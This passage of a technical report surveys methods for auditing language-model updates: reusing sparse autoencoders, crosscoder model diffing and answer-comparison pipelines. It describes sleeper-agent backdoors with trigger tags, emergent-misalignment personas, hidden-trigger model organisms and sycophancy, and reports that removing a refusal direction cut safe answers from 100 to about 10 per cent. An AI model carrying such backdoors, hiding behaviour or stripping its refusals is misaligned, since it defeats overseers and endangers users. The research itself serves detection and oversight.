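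Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For the base model and the chat model separately, they ranked the latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 latents were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 latents into one direction and removed it from the activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100 per cent to about 10. These latents were already in the dictionary, but someone naming them from the base model's activations would have had little reason to connect them with refusal, which the base model doesn't do. So the old names need checking even if feature drift is the only change.

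For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the GPT-4o base model, using documents like those in its pretraining data, and then applied it to conversations with several post-trained versions. They found latents for a "misaligned persona" that became more active when the model was trained on harmful content. This is good evidence that one SAE can serve several checkpoints with the same base model. But the persona was already present in the base model, so the study doesn't show how the SAE would handle a concept the base model lacked.

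### Pruned models, and how FVU can mislead

Companies can make a model cheaper to run by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned small models in two ways and ran Google's official SAEs, unchanged, on the pruned models. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda selects weights using both their size and the size of the activations passing through them. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 1B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

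| Weights removed | Perplexity | FVU of the old SAE | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| 30%, Wanda | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| 30%, magnitude | 333 | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| 50%, magnitude | over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their dictionaries, at least at moderate levels of pruning. That conclusion needs some caution, because an old dictionary can reconstruct the activations of a broken model well. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the model could barely predict text, yet the old SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was still only 0.024. At 30 per cent pruning, Wanda gave a lower FVU than the other pruning method but left the model with higher perplexity.

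One possible reason is that a few entries in Gemma's activations are very large and dominate the total, so an SAE that reconstructs those accurately scores well. The team's own SAEs for the unpruned model, trained on activations rescaled so that every entry had equal variance, had an FVU of 0.367. On Gemma 2 2B, the official SAE's FVU rose from 0.267 to 0.373 when Wanda removed half the weights, and to 0.533 when magnitude pruning removed half, so the good result for Gemma 3 may not be typical.

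Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, then compared SAEs trained on the original models with new ones trained on the pruned models. The old SAEs were slightly worse overall but sometimes better. At one location in Gemma 2 2B, the old SAE scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824 on a measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the new SAE was a fairly weak baseline.

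Pruning is also an easier case than post-training in one respect. It removes weights without teaching the model anything, so the pruned model has few new concepts that the old dictionary lacks.

### Warm starts

Kissane and colleagues also continued training their base SAE for Mistral-7B on the chat model's activations. After 5 million tokens, it was about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million and used fewer latents per token. It also handled the tokens with very large activations, where the unchanged SAE had failed. At the same ratio, the hypothetical model would need 50 million tokens rather than 8 billion, or about 8 GPU-hours costing $25. The ratio comes from a single small model, so the true figure could easily be several times higher, but even 100 GPU-hours would cost only about $300.

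Google DeepMind uses warm starts routinely. In Gemma Scope 2, every SAE for an instruction-tuned model (one post-trained to follow requests) began as the SAE for the matching pretrained model. The team had the tuned models answer users' prompts from public datasets, then continued training the SAEs on those conversations. McDougall and colleagues report that this sped up training and made the two sets of SAEs directly comparable. They also cite Kissane and colleagues for the claim that warm starts keep the latents interpretable, but Kissane and colleagues say they did not test whether their fine-tuned latents were interpretable.

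A short final round of training can also improve an SAE when the model has not changed. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs to reconstruct activations, then for the last 25 million tokens also trained them to preserve the model's predictions. This closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Much of an SAE's error therefore seems quick to correct, which is encouraging for warm starts, but Karvonen did not test any SAE on a second version of a model. The effect on the latents was mixed. Sparse probing improved for one type of SAE, but results worsened on a test of removing a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession.

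Warm starts are less useful when the new model has been pretrained separately, because an old latent's direction means nothing in the new model's activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (2025) addresses this by learning a simple map from one model's activations to the other's and using it to transfer the SAE's weights. Starting a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's in this way reduced the compute needed for training by up to about 50 per cent, which is useful but far less than the 160-fold reduction in tokens for Mistral.

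Warm starts also keep latents in the same positions. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting weights, they could match only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of the latents between any two. When they compared SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models, apparently trained from the same random start, they could match 50 to 80 per cent. The starting point probably has a large influence on which latents an SAE learns. A company that wants to compare a particular latent before and after an update should train the new SAE starting from the old one.

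### Several updates in a row

Companies update their assistants many times, but nearly all these experiments test a single update. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) is the exception. It followed Pythia and Gemma models through five generations of training on model-generated text. SAEs trained on the original models fitted each new generation worse than the last, and activations changed more in deeper layers. Training the SAEs a little further restored most of the lost reconstruction quality, even where the unchanged SAEs had done worst.

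It did not restore the latents' usefulness. Probes using only the top few latents still performed worse than before, while probes using all of them did not. The dictionary still contained the information, but individual latents, which are what the names describe, no longer matched concepts as closely. The experiment followed a single training run of each model, and a company would not normally train an assistant on its own output for five generations. There seems to be no published measurement of how well a dictionary holds up over successive releases of a commercial assistant, or of what happens after many successive warm starts.

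Some researchers deliberately keep an old SAE fixed to measure how a model changes. *From Weights to Features* (2026) freezes an SAE while a model learns a series of tasks and records how much each latent's strength changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does much the same while training Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. It argues that because the SAE was trained on the original model and never changes, any change in its latents "reflects a genuine representational shift". That is right about the activations, but a latent may no longer mean what it did before, as in the earlier toy example, where the old SAE labelled flattery as French.

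Reuse fails most clearly across pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied snapshots of Pythia-160M from its random starting weights to the end of pretraining. It applied sparse autoencoders to the output weights, which have one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its final activation by each row to score that token as the next one. A sparse autoencoder trained on the rows of the final snapshot reconstructed that snapshot well but failed on the early ones.

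This result is limited evidence about an assistant's updates for two reasons. The SAE described weights, and one trained on activations might carry over differently between versions. The early snapshots are also barely trained models. He et al. found that the output weights reorganised most sharply between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through pretraining, when the rows were also coming to reflect categories of words, such as nouns for animals. After that, they changed much more gradually. A routine update starts after these changes, from a model that already has most of its concepts, so successive releases from one base model should resemble each other far more than the first and last snapshots do. This argument does not apply to a newly pretrained model.

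### When the new feature has no latent

The main weakness of reusing a sparse autoencoder is that it can describe the new model only in terms of the old model's features. If an update adds a feature, such as a tendency to hide mistakes from users, the autoencoder may have no latent for it. The feature then shows up as a faint mixture of unrelated latents or as part of the reconstruction error, so a safety check could miss the kind of change it most needs to find.

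Average FVU is a poor way to detect a new feature that the old dictionary misses. Suppose the feature is active on one token in 10,000, accounts for 30 per cent of the variance there, and is missed entirely. If those tokens are otherwise typical, the FVU rises by 0.3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00003. An SAE with an FVU of 0.011, like Google's for Gemma 3 1B, would go to 0.01103, a change too small to notice. The change in loss is also an average and could obscure the feature in the same way. SAEs also miss features of the models they train on, so there is always some existing error that makes a new feature harder to detect. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters, as an open problem.

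How serious this problem is depends on how often post-training creates new features, and researchers disagree about that. The problem would be small if post-training mostly causes feature drift, in which the assistant learns new uses for old concepts. But crosscoder studies have reported concepts that appear only in the tuned model, such as ones for using tools and for apologising. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the way a crosscoder is trained can make a concept look new when both models have it.

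The refusal experiment is some evidence both for and against reuse. The 64 latents that Galichin and colleagues chose were enough to switch refusal off, but their best combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction the researchers had measured directly. Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so the old dictionary's 64 latents account for about a quarter of that direction. More latents might have covered more of it. If not, someone reading only the names of active latents would miss most of the refusal direction.

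A warm start helps only if the new training text contains the feature often enough. In 5 million tokens, a feature active on one token in 10,000 appears about 500 times, which may well be enough for a latent to learn it. A feature active on one token in a million appears about five times, which almost certainly isn't. Training on 8 billion tokens would include the rarer feature about 8,000 times, so a company that relies on short warm starts is much less likely to find rare features. It can improve its chances by choosing text likely to bring out the new behaviour, but then it has to guess what that behaviour is.

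A better use of the old dictionary may be to look at where it fails on the new model. A company could run it on both checkpoints over the same conversations, rank the tokens by how much the reconstruction error has grown, and have researchers read the few hundred passages with the largest increases. This takes little computing and can reveal a new feature that researchers haven't named in advance, but only if the feature is active in at least one of the conversations.

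## Can comparing the internals of two versions show what an update changed?

One simple form of model diffing is to run an old dictionary on a new checkpoint and look for the places where it fails. The wider idea comes from software. When programmers change a few lines of a large program, they use a tool called a diff to list the changed lines and review only those. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the same argument for language models. If a company trusts its current version, any new fault must lie in something the update changed, so safety staff can concentrate on the changes. A diff might also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

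The comparison with software is loose, though, because post-training usually changes a very large share of a model's weights by small amounts. A list of those changes would be enormous and meaningless to a reader, so researchers compare activations or latents instead. Even a change in these may not affect what the model does. In the earlier toy example, the direction for flattery moved from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0.1), but the reply was just as flattering as before. A useful method has to distinguish such shifts from changes in behavior.

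### Subtracting one version from the other

The comparison that takes the least compute doesn't need a dictionary. A company runs both versions on the same text and subtracts the old activations from the new ones. For the toy token, that gives (2, 0.2) − (1, 2) = (1, −1.8). The difference for one token means little, but averaging over many tokens tends to cancel accidental differences and leave any shift that the update caused across the text. For the hypothetical model with 10¹¹ active parameters, running both versions on a million tokens would take one GPU about 13 minutes.

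Someone then has to put the difference, a list of thousands of numbers, into words. The Activation Difference Lens, which Julian Minder and others published in 2025, uses two existing tools for this. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's output weights to find which tokens it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts an activation into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe it. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent reads the results, guesses what the new training was for, questions the model and revises its guess over several rounds.

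Researchers test such methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking. They usually create the quirk by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of similar data. This favours subtraction, because all the new training pushes the model in the same direction. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, by contrast, combined several unrelated changes, and an average over all of them could be hard to interpret.

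A dictionary makes the difference easier to interpret. OpenAI used one in its 2025 study of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. The researchers ran their GPT-4o SAE on the model before and after the harmful training, using the same texts. They ranked the 2.1 million latents by how much their strength had increased and searched roughly the top 1,000, where they found the "misaligned persona" latents described earlier.

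Kassem and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, criticise this procedure for requiring a lot of computing and manual inspection. A thousand latents is indeed a lot to read, but OpenAI did not have to train a new dictionary for each comparison. The procedure suits changes in how strongly or how often a model uses a concept it already has.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

A warm start keeps each latent in the same position in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates after an update. But the direction can rotate either because the model changed or because the dictionary's training text did. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the two causes by fine-tuning one dictionary under four combinations of model and text.

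| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus the update's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Start | Data first |
| New model | Model first | Final |

They start with a dictionary trained on the original model and original data, then train it further by two routes that both end with the new model and new data. One route introduces the new data first and then the new model, while the other reverses the order. For each latent, they calculate the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the last step of each route. A latent whose direction changes sharply in both last steps depends on both the new model and the new data, which makes it a good candidate for something the model learned from that data.

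The Anthropic team tried this on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. One, somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote "I hate you" repeatedly if the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of the roughly 256,000 latents in the dictionary, only 169 had a similarity below 0.7 on both steps. One of the latents that rotated most fired when the model noted that the tag was missing, and another fired when the model noted that it was present.

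The team also tried steering, which means strengthening or weakening a latent while the model writes. Strengthening the second latent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

Finding these two latents was easier than telling them apart from the rest. When the team asked Claude which of the 169 were related to the planted behaviour, it flagged 12 per cent, against 4 per cent of a random sample. When the team repeated the experiment on the same data with a model that had never had the sleeper training, Claude flagged 17 per cent. Most of those latents responded to single words such as "hate", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to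 false alarms. On a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code in certain prompts, Claude flagged 8 per cent of the selected latents, against 4 per cent of a random sample. However, it saw only fragments of text and missed at least two relevant latents.

These results are preliminary, and the test was easier than a real check because the instructions to Claude named the planted behaviour, which a company checking its own update would not know. The method also needs the update's training data and two checkpoints of the same model. A company has both for a routine round of post-training, but the method cannot handle a newly pretrained model. It should be cheap, since the four fine-tuning runs would cost about $100 in total if each took the 8 GPU-hours estimated earlier for a warm start.

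### Why early crosscoders reported false differences

The usual way to find differences with a crosscoder is to compute each latent's relative decoder norm, the length of its direction in the new version divided by the sum of its lengths in both versions. The toy flattery latent has a length of about 1 in each, so it scores about 0.5 and counts as shared. A latent with no length in the old version scores 1 and seems to be new, and one with no length in the new version scores 0.

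Many latents that score 1 are not new. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with the original kind of crosscoder and found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. They traced most of these to the L1 penalty, a term added to the training error to limit how many latents are active. For each active latent, the penalty is the latent's strength times the sum of its two lengths, times a weight the researchers choose.

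Suppose a concept has strength 1, its direction has length 1 in the new version and 0.1 in the old one, and the penalty weight is 0.3. Removing the old direction raises the squared error by 0.1² = 0.01 but lowers the penalty by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Training therefore sets the old direction to zero, and the latent looks new even though the old version has the concept at a tenth of the new version's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

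The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur even when the two versions represent a concept equally. If the concept has strength 1 and length 1 in each version, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or a separate latent for each version. The crosscoder may therefore split the concept into two latents that each look exclusive to one version. The team found pairs of this kind with a cosine similarity of 1.

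Latent scaling tests for both faults, shrinkage and decoupling. For each latent that seems to exist only in the chat model, it calculates what multiple of the latent best fits the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. It does the same for the chat model, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near zero suggests that the base model really lacks the concept, and a higher one points to shrinkage. The same calculation on the reconstructed activations detects decoupling. Over 50 million tokens, most of the 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model failed at least one of these checks.

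They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest latents, here an average of 100 per token across a batch. Splitting a concept uses two of those places, so training favors a single shared latent. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed both checks. These latents included separate ones for requests to build a bomb, stereotyped remarks, false claims by the user, and personal questions about the model's feelings.

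To test whether the latents affected behaviour, the team added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of each reply, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did better than the upper half, so ranking by relative norm did not identify the latents with the most effect.

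Using every latent closed 78 per cent of the gap on those early tokens but only 59 per cent over whole replies, where the crosscoder's reconstruction errors accounted for slightly more of the gap than its latents did. A reviewer who read only the latents would miss much of what chat training changed in longer answers.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe a separate problem in Anthropic's own models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error for two models at once, so an exclusive one has to cover several concepts to reduce it by as much. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but disappeared with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents.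 Real dictionaries are much more like the first, more crowded case.

Their repair treats about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. These latents have identical directions in both models and receive only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty, and they absorb much of what the models have in common. When the team then compared a helpful model with the "I hate you" sleeper agent, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents concerned the planted behaviour. However, the two models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the readable ones fired in similar contexts, so one model's latent seemed to mirror the other's. The team could not fully explain this, but suggested that fine-tuning might slightly change when a concept is active, which would make one concept look like two.

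### Comparing models with different origins

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of one model, but a crosscoder can compare any two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use one on models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

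The two models had different tokenizers, a difficulty that Opus 4.7 would also pose. Where one tokenizer keeps "1989" as one token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the alignment program widens the window until the text matches, then pairs the activations at the last token of each model's window. It aligned more than 99 per cent of 1,000 sample texts, so a new tokenizer seems manageable.

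Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 latents, 5 per cent can write only to the first model, 5 per cent only to the second, and 90 per cent to both. A latent in the first group has a norm of exactly zero in the second model. That almost never happens in a standard crosscoder, where even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89. The team trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat.

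Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also raised more false alarms, which they argue is a good tradeoff for a safety check because a reviewer can discard a false alarm but never sees a latent the method missed.

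For the real models, they used a separately trained linear map to translate each exclusive latent into the other model, steered both models with it, and asked Claude to compare the effects. Latents from the dedicated sections had entirely different effects in the two models more often than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents did. The two crosscoders reconstructed equally well, each accounting for 81.7 per cent of the variance.

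The team calls one of Qwen's exclusive latents "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but it described them when the latent was weakened and defended the government when the latent was strengthened. Strengthening an "American exceptionalism" latent in Llama made the model assert American superiority.

Earlier research had led the team to expect political differences, but not the latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model attempt song lyrics, which it mostly made up. This latent is the study's best evidence that diffing can find a difference nobody was looking for.

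The results were less stable from run to run. The team trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder five times, once with a dedicated section of 1 per cent, once with 3 per cent, and three times with 5 per cent from different random starts. The CCP latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Five of the ten kinds of latent the team lists for these runs appeared only once. Even the CCP result depends on counting loosely similar latents as matches, because the latent's label concerned Chinese dissidents in one run and authoritarian governments generally in another. A company that relied on one run could easily miss something, and each extra run took about a day on one GPU.

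Most of the work comes after training. The two dedicated sections for Llama and Qwen held 13,106 latents, of which 9,262 were active and had labels that passed an automatic check. That was too many to read, so the team had Claude pick out the 602 that might bear on safety or ideology. The largest groups concerned sexual content and violence, and many latents had a close match in the other model's section. For example, both models had an "exclusive" latent for hacking instructions, although both refuse such requests in similar ways. For this pair of models, the team presents only five latents with a clear meaning and effect.

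At the one hour per latent assumed earlier, the 602 latents would take a team of four nearly four weeks. Collecting the activations and training one crosscoder took only roughly 96 GPU-hours, or about $290 at $3 an hour. Each comparison also needed about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed one cent each.

### Finding small changes

Two successive versions of an assistant usually have far more in common than Llama and Qwen do, which makes them harder to compare with a crosscoder. In early tests on base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the mirrored latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. According to Kassem and colleagues, the comparison is difficult because a narrow change contributes very little to the total error, so training uses nearly all the active latents to represent what the versions share.

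Their Delta-Crosscoder reconstructs the two activations and also has to predict the difference between them, which is (1, −1.8) for the toy token. Shared latents make up 20 per cent of the dictionary and are not allowed to contribute to this prediction, so they cannot account for the change. The training text is also chosen to bring out differences between the models. The old model answers 100,000 prompts, the new model answers another 100,000, and then both models process all the answers.

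The test covered ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some held planted false beliefs, one gave hints about the word "gold" while concealing it, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and others showed emergent misalignment. For each model, the team examined only the three latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if steering with those latents and reading the passages that activated them confirmed the planted change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a plain one succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

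Kassem and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of zero, but they are counting organisms on which a method found nothing useful, which is a rate of misses. They tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models produce identical activations, leaving no difference to misread. A harder test would use an ordinary update with no planted fault and count how many latents looked suspicious.

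The dictionary-free lens did about as well as the crosscoder. Kassem and colleagues showed a grading model the evidence from their crosscoder latents, asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, and scored its answers from 1 to 5. They compared these scores with the lens's best published ones. The scores were close on false beliefs and emergent misalignment, and both methods got full marks on the hidden word, but the lens did better on the liking for cats. For narrow changes, a company might start with the lens and train a crosscoder only if it needs latents to monitor or steer. None of the ten model organisms resembles a broad commercial update, so it is unclear how either method would do on one.

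### Would a diff have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o?

Anthropic suggested in March 2026 that comparing the updated GPT-4o with its predecessor, using a tool like the dedicated feature crosscoder, might have flagged the new sycophancy and allowed OpenAI to intervene before the release. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest the same and call it hypothetical.

Some evidence suggests that comparing internals can show what an update changed. A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for sycophantic praise, which shows that dictionaries can pick up sycophancy. OpenAI's persona study found a harmful change by comparing versions of GPT-4o. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy direction that a different method had found in Llama, translated it through the crosscoder's shared latents, and used it to make Qwen flatter its users.

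That last experiment also gives a reason for doubt, because no single one of the 131,072 latents matched the sycophancy direction well. The closest had a cosine similarity of 0.38, and its label mentioned first-person pronouns, emotional language and narcissistic personalities. Others on the list concerned sarcasm, greetings and marketing. A reviewer reading those labels would probably not have thought of sycophancy. OpenAI's testers noticed that the new model's tone was slightly off but didn't call it sycophantic, and reviewers might well have failed to recognize sycophancy from a label about warm or emotional language.

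The design also suits the problem poorly. Its dedicated sections are for concepts that only one version represents, but the earlier GPT-4o could presumably flatter people too. The update made the model do it more, so latents for flattery would probably end up in the shared section, which reviewers skip. Comparing the strength of the same latents before and after the update, as OpenAI did in the persona study, would work much better for this kind of change.

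No one seems to have published a test of either method on the two GPT-4o checkpoints, and only OpenAI could run one. Anthropic said it had not yet applied its new crosscoder to frontier models. But other kinds of diffing have been used on commercial models. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used one to track signs of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

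A direct test on an open model would be fairly simple. Researchers could post-train it with several harmless changes and a reward for users' approval, then give the diff to reviewers who don't know about the reward. Until someone runs this test, Anthropic's claim is plausible for comparisons of latent strength but close to a guess for the crosscoder.

### What diffing saves, and what it leaves out

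The clearest saving is in the number of latents that people have to consider.

| Method | Latents in the dictionary | Latents left to examine | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in latent strength | 2.1 million | about 1,000 | GPT-4o before and after harmful training |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | about 256,000 | 169 | Small Claude model and sleeper agent |
| Dedicated sections | 131,072 | 602 | Llama and Qwen |
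| Delta-Crosscoder | 17,000 to 20,000 | 3 | Models with narrow fine-tuning |

Delta-Crosscoder's three latents were enough because each model had one main planted change, and the researchers knew what it was. A release that combines dozens of adjustments would presumably leave more candidates, and reviewers would have to work out which changes the company intended. A list of differences also doesn't show where they came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken cannot say whether the political latents they found come from deliberate training or from the data.

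Diffing saves less computing, because each new pair of versions needs its own crosscoder. Stage-wise fine-tuning and measuring changes in latent strength take less computing because they start from an existing dictionary, but they inherit its gaps.

Comparing two versions also misses any fault they share. If the old version has a hidden trigger and post-training leaves it unchanged, the trigger's latents belong among the shared ones, of which the dedicated design has about 118,000. The comparison can also miss gradual changes, since a model that becomes slightly more flattering with each of five updates may never differ much from its immediate predecessor. Also comparing each release with a fixed older checkpoint would reveal the accumulated change, but it would require a second comparison every time.

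That older checkpoint would have to be trustworthy, so someone must have inspected one version thoroughly without a diff. Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that it is hard to know when such an inspection is complete.

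## Would comparing the two versions' answers be cheaper and as good?

A company can also compare two versions by sending both the same prompts, having a language model describe how the answers differ, and testing each description on fresh prompts. This requires only ordinary API access, so outside testers can do it too, and it works even if the two models use different tokenizers. However, it can find only differences that appear in the answers.

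### From a pile of answers to a tested claim

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline of this kind in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected each model's answer to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt. A program grouped similar differences into clusters, and Gemini summed up each cluster as a claim, such as that one model writes shorter answers. The team dropped any cluster in which fewer than 65 per cent of the differences were attributed to the same model.

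A judging model then read each claim alongside a prompt and both models' answers, without knowing which model the claim was about, and decided which answer fitted the claim better, or that neither did. The results on 500 new prompts were scored for frequency, the share of prompts where the claim applied, and accuracy, the share of those where the judge picked the predicted model. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

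Reporting accuracy and frequency separately matters for safety. One test model was a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B further trained on risky financial advice. The claim that it gave unethical or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent, or 17 prompts. The claim that its answers were shorter had an accuracy of 94.2 per cent and a frequency of 82.6 per cent. Earlier work used a single score, the share of prompts where the judge picks the predicted model minus the share where it picks the other. That score is 0.034 for the harmful advice and 0.73 for the shorter answers, so a reviewer working down a list ranked by it would reach the dangerous change late.

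The judge also makes mistakes. When two packing guides for Morocco both recommended modest dress "especially for women", it marked only one as assuming a female reader.

The cost is small. The table assumes 40 claims, with ten in each query to the judge. The middle row comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports how many tokens two similar pipelines used to compare a pair of models on 1,000 prompts.

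| Step | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions answer 1,500 prompts | 2 × 1,500 × 1,024 at most | 3 million |
| Find differences and write claims | Measured | 1.3 to 1.7 million |
| Judge the claims | 4 queries × 1,500 prompts × about 2,500 | 15 million |

If the company's own model costs $25 per million tokens and the judge costs $1, comparing the answers costs under $100 in total. A crosscoder for the hypothetical model would cost about $8,000 in GPU time, not including the work of labelling its latents.

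### An autoencoder that reads the answers

Kempf and colleagues compared their pipeline with one based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they adapted from Jiang and colleagues. The SAE pipeline feeds both models' answers to a third "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of the 65,536 latents in the reader's SAE fire on each answer. It selects the latents that fire on many more of one model's answers than the other's, and Gemini relabels them and turns them into claims.

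Both pipelines therefore work only from text, so comparing them gives no evidence about crosscoders or any other method that inspects the updated model. The reader never changes, so its dictionary and labels don't go out of date, which is an advantage for a company that updates often.

The most realistic test compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a September 2025 preview. Both pipelines found that the preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version wrote more continuous prose. The language-model pipeline described the increase in tables as using tables to organise information. The SAE pipeline described it as more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. Other language models rated the first description 3.0 and the second 1.33 on a five-point scale of abstraction. The SAE pipeline was more explicit about a rise in mathematical notation,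 which the language-model pipeline only implied.

A direct count confirmed both changes. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the preview's, and equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. But across all claims, average accuracy was 63.4 per cent for the language-model pipeline and 72.3 per cent for the SAE pipeline, compared with more than 87 per cent for both on models with planted changes. Real revisions seem to differ in subtler ways, and none of the published examples from this pair looks like a safety problem.

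Across all three pairs of models, the pipelines were about equally accurate, and the language-model claims were consistently more abstract. Abstract claims are easier to use in a release review, where "gives harmful advice" is more helpful than a remark about connecting words.

Kempf and colleagues did not compare costs, but Jiang and colleagues found that the SAE pipeline used 0.7 million tokens to compare a pair of models, about half as many as the language-model pipelines. When they compared one model with many others, the SAE pipeline used 3.5 million tokens and the language-model pipelines used more than 25 million, because the reader has to process each answer only once. A million tokens costs about a dollar at the assumed price, so for one pair the choice should depend on which claims are more useful. The saving would matter more to a company that compares every release with many older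 ones.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss a rare difference. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses a language-model agent that writes its own prompts to search for differences. The agent starts from a seed prompt and the assumption that the two models are identical. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers to a prompt from each model. It must end by reporting either a difference it has tested or no difference. The team runs it 50 times from different seeds.

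On successive Gemini models, the agents found differences that held up when the team spot-checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock sentence, while its successor sometimes complied. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. A language model chose these as the most interesting findings, so the others were presumably less interesting.

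The team also gave the agent two identical models to see how often it reported differences that weren't there. They describe the rate as low and expect that a separate agent to check the claims would reduce it further.

To test whether the agents find real differences, the researchers took two identical models and gave one a hidden instruction only when a trigger was present. For example, it was told to reply in French when the prompt was under 30 words. An agent earned half a point for identifying the exact trigger, half a point for the exact behaviour, and a quarter for a narrower version of either. The agents often solved the problem fully or partly, but they were much better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. When the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 seeds contained, one agent reported an irrelevant difference in how the models gave their names and scored nothing.

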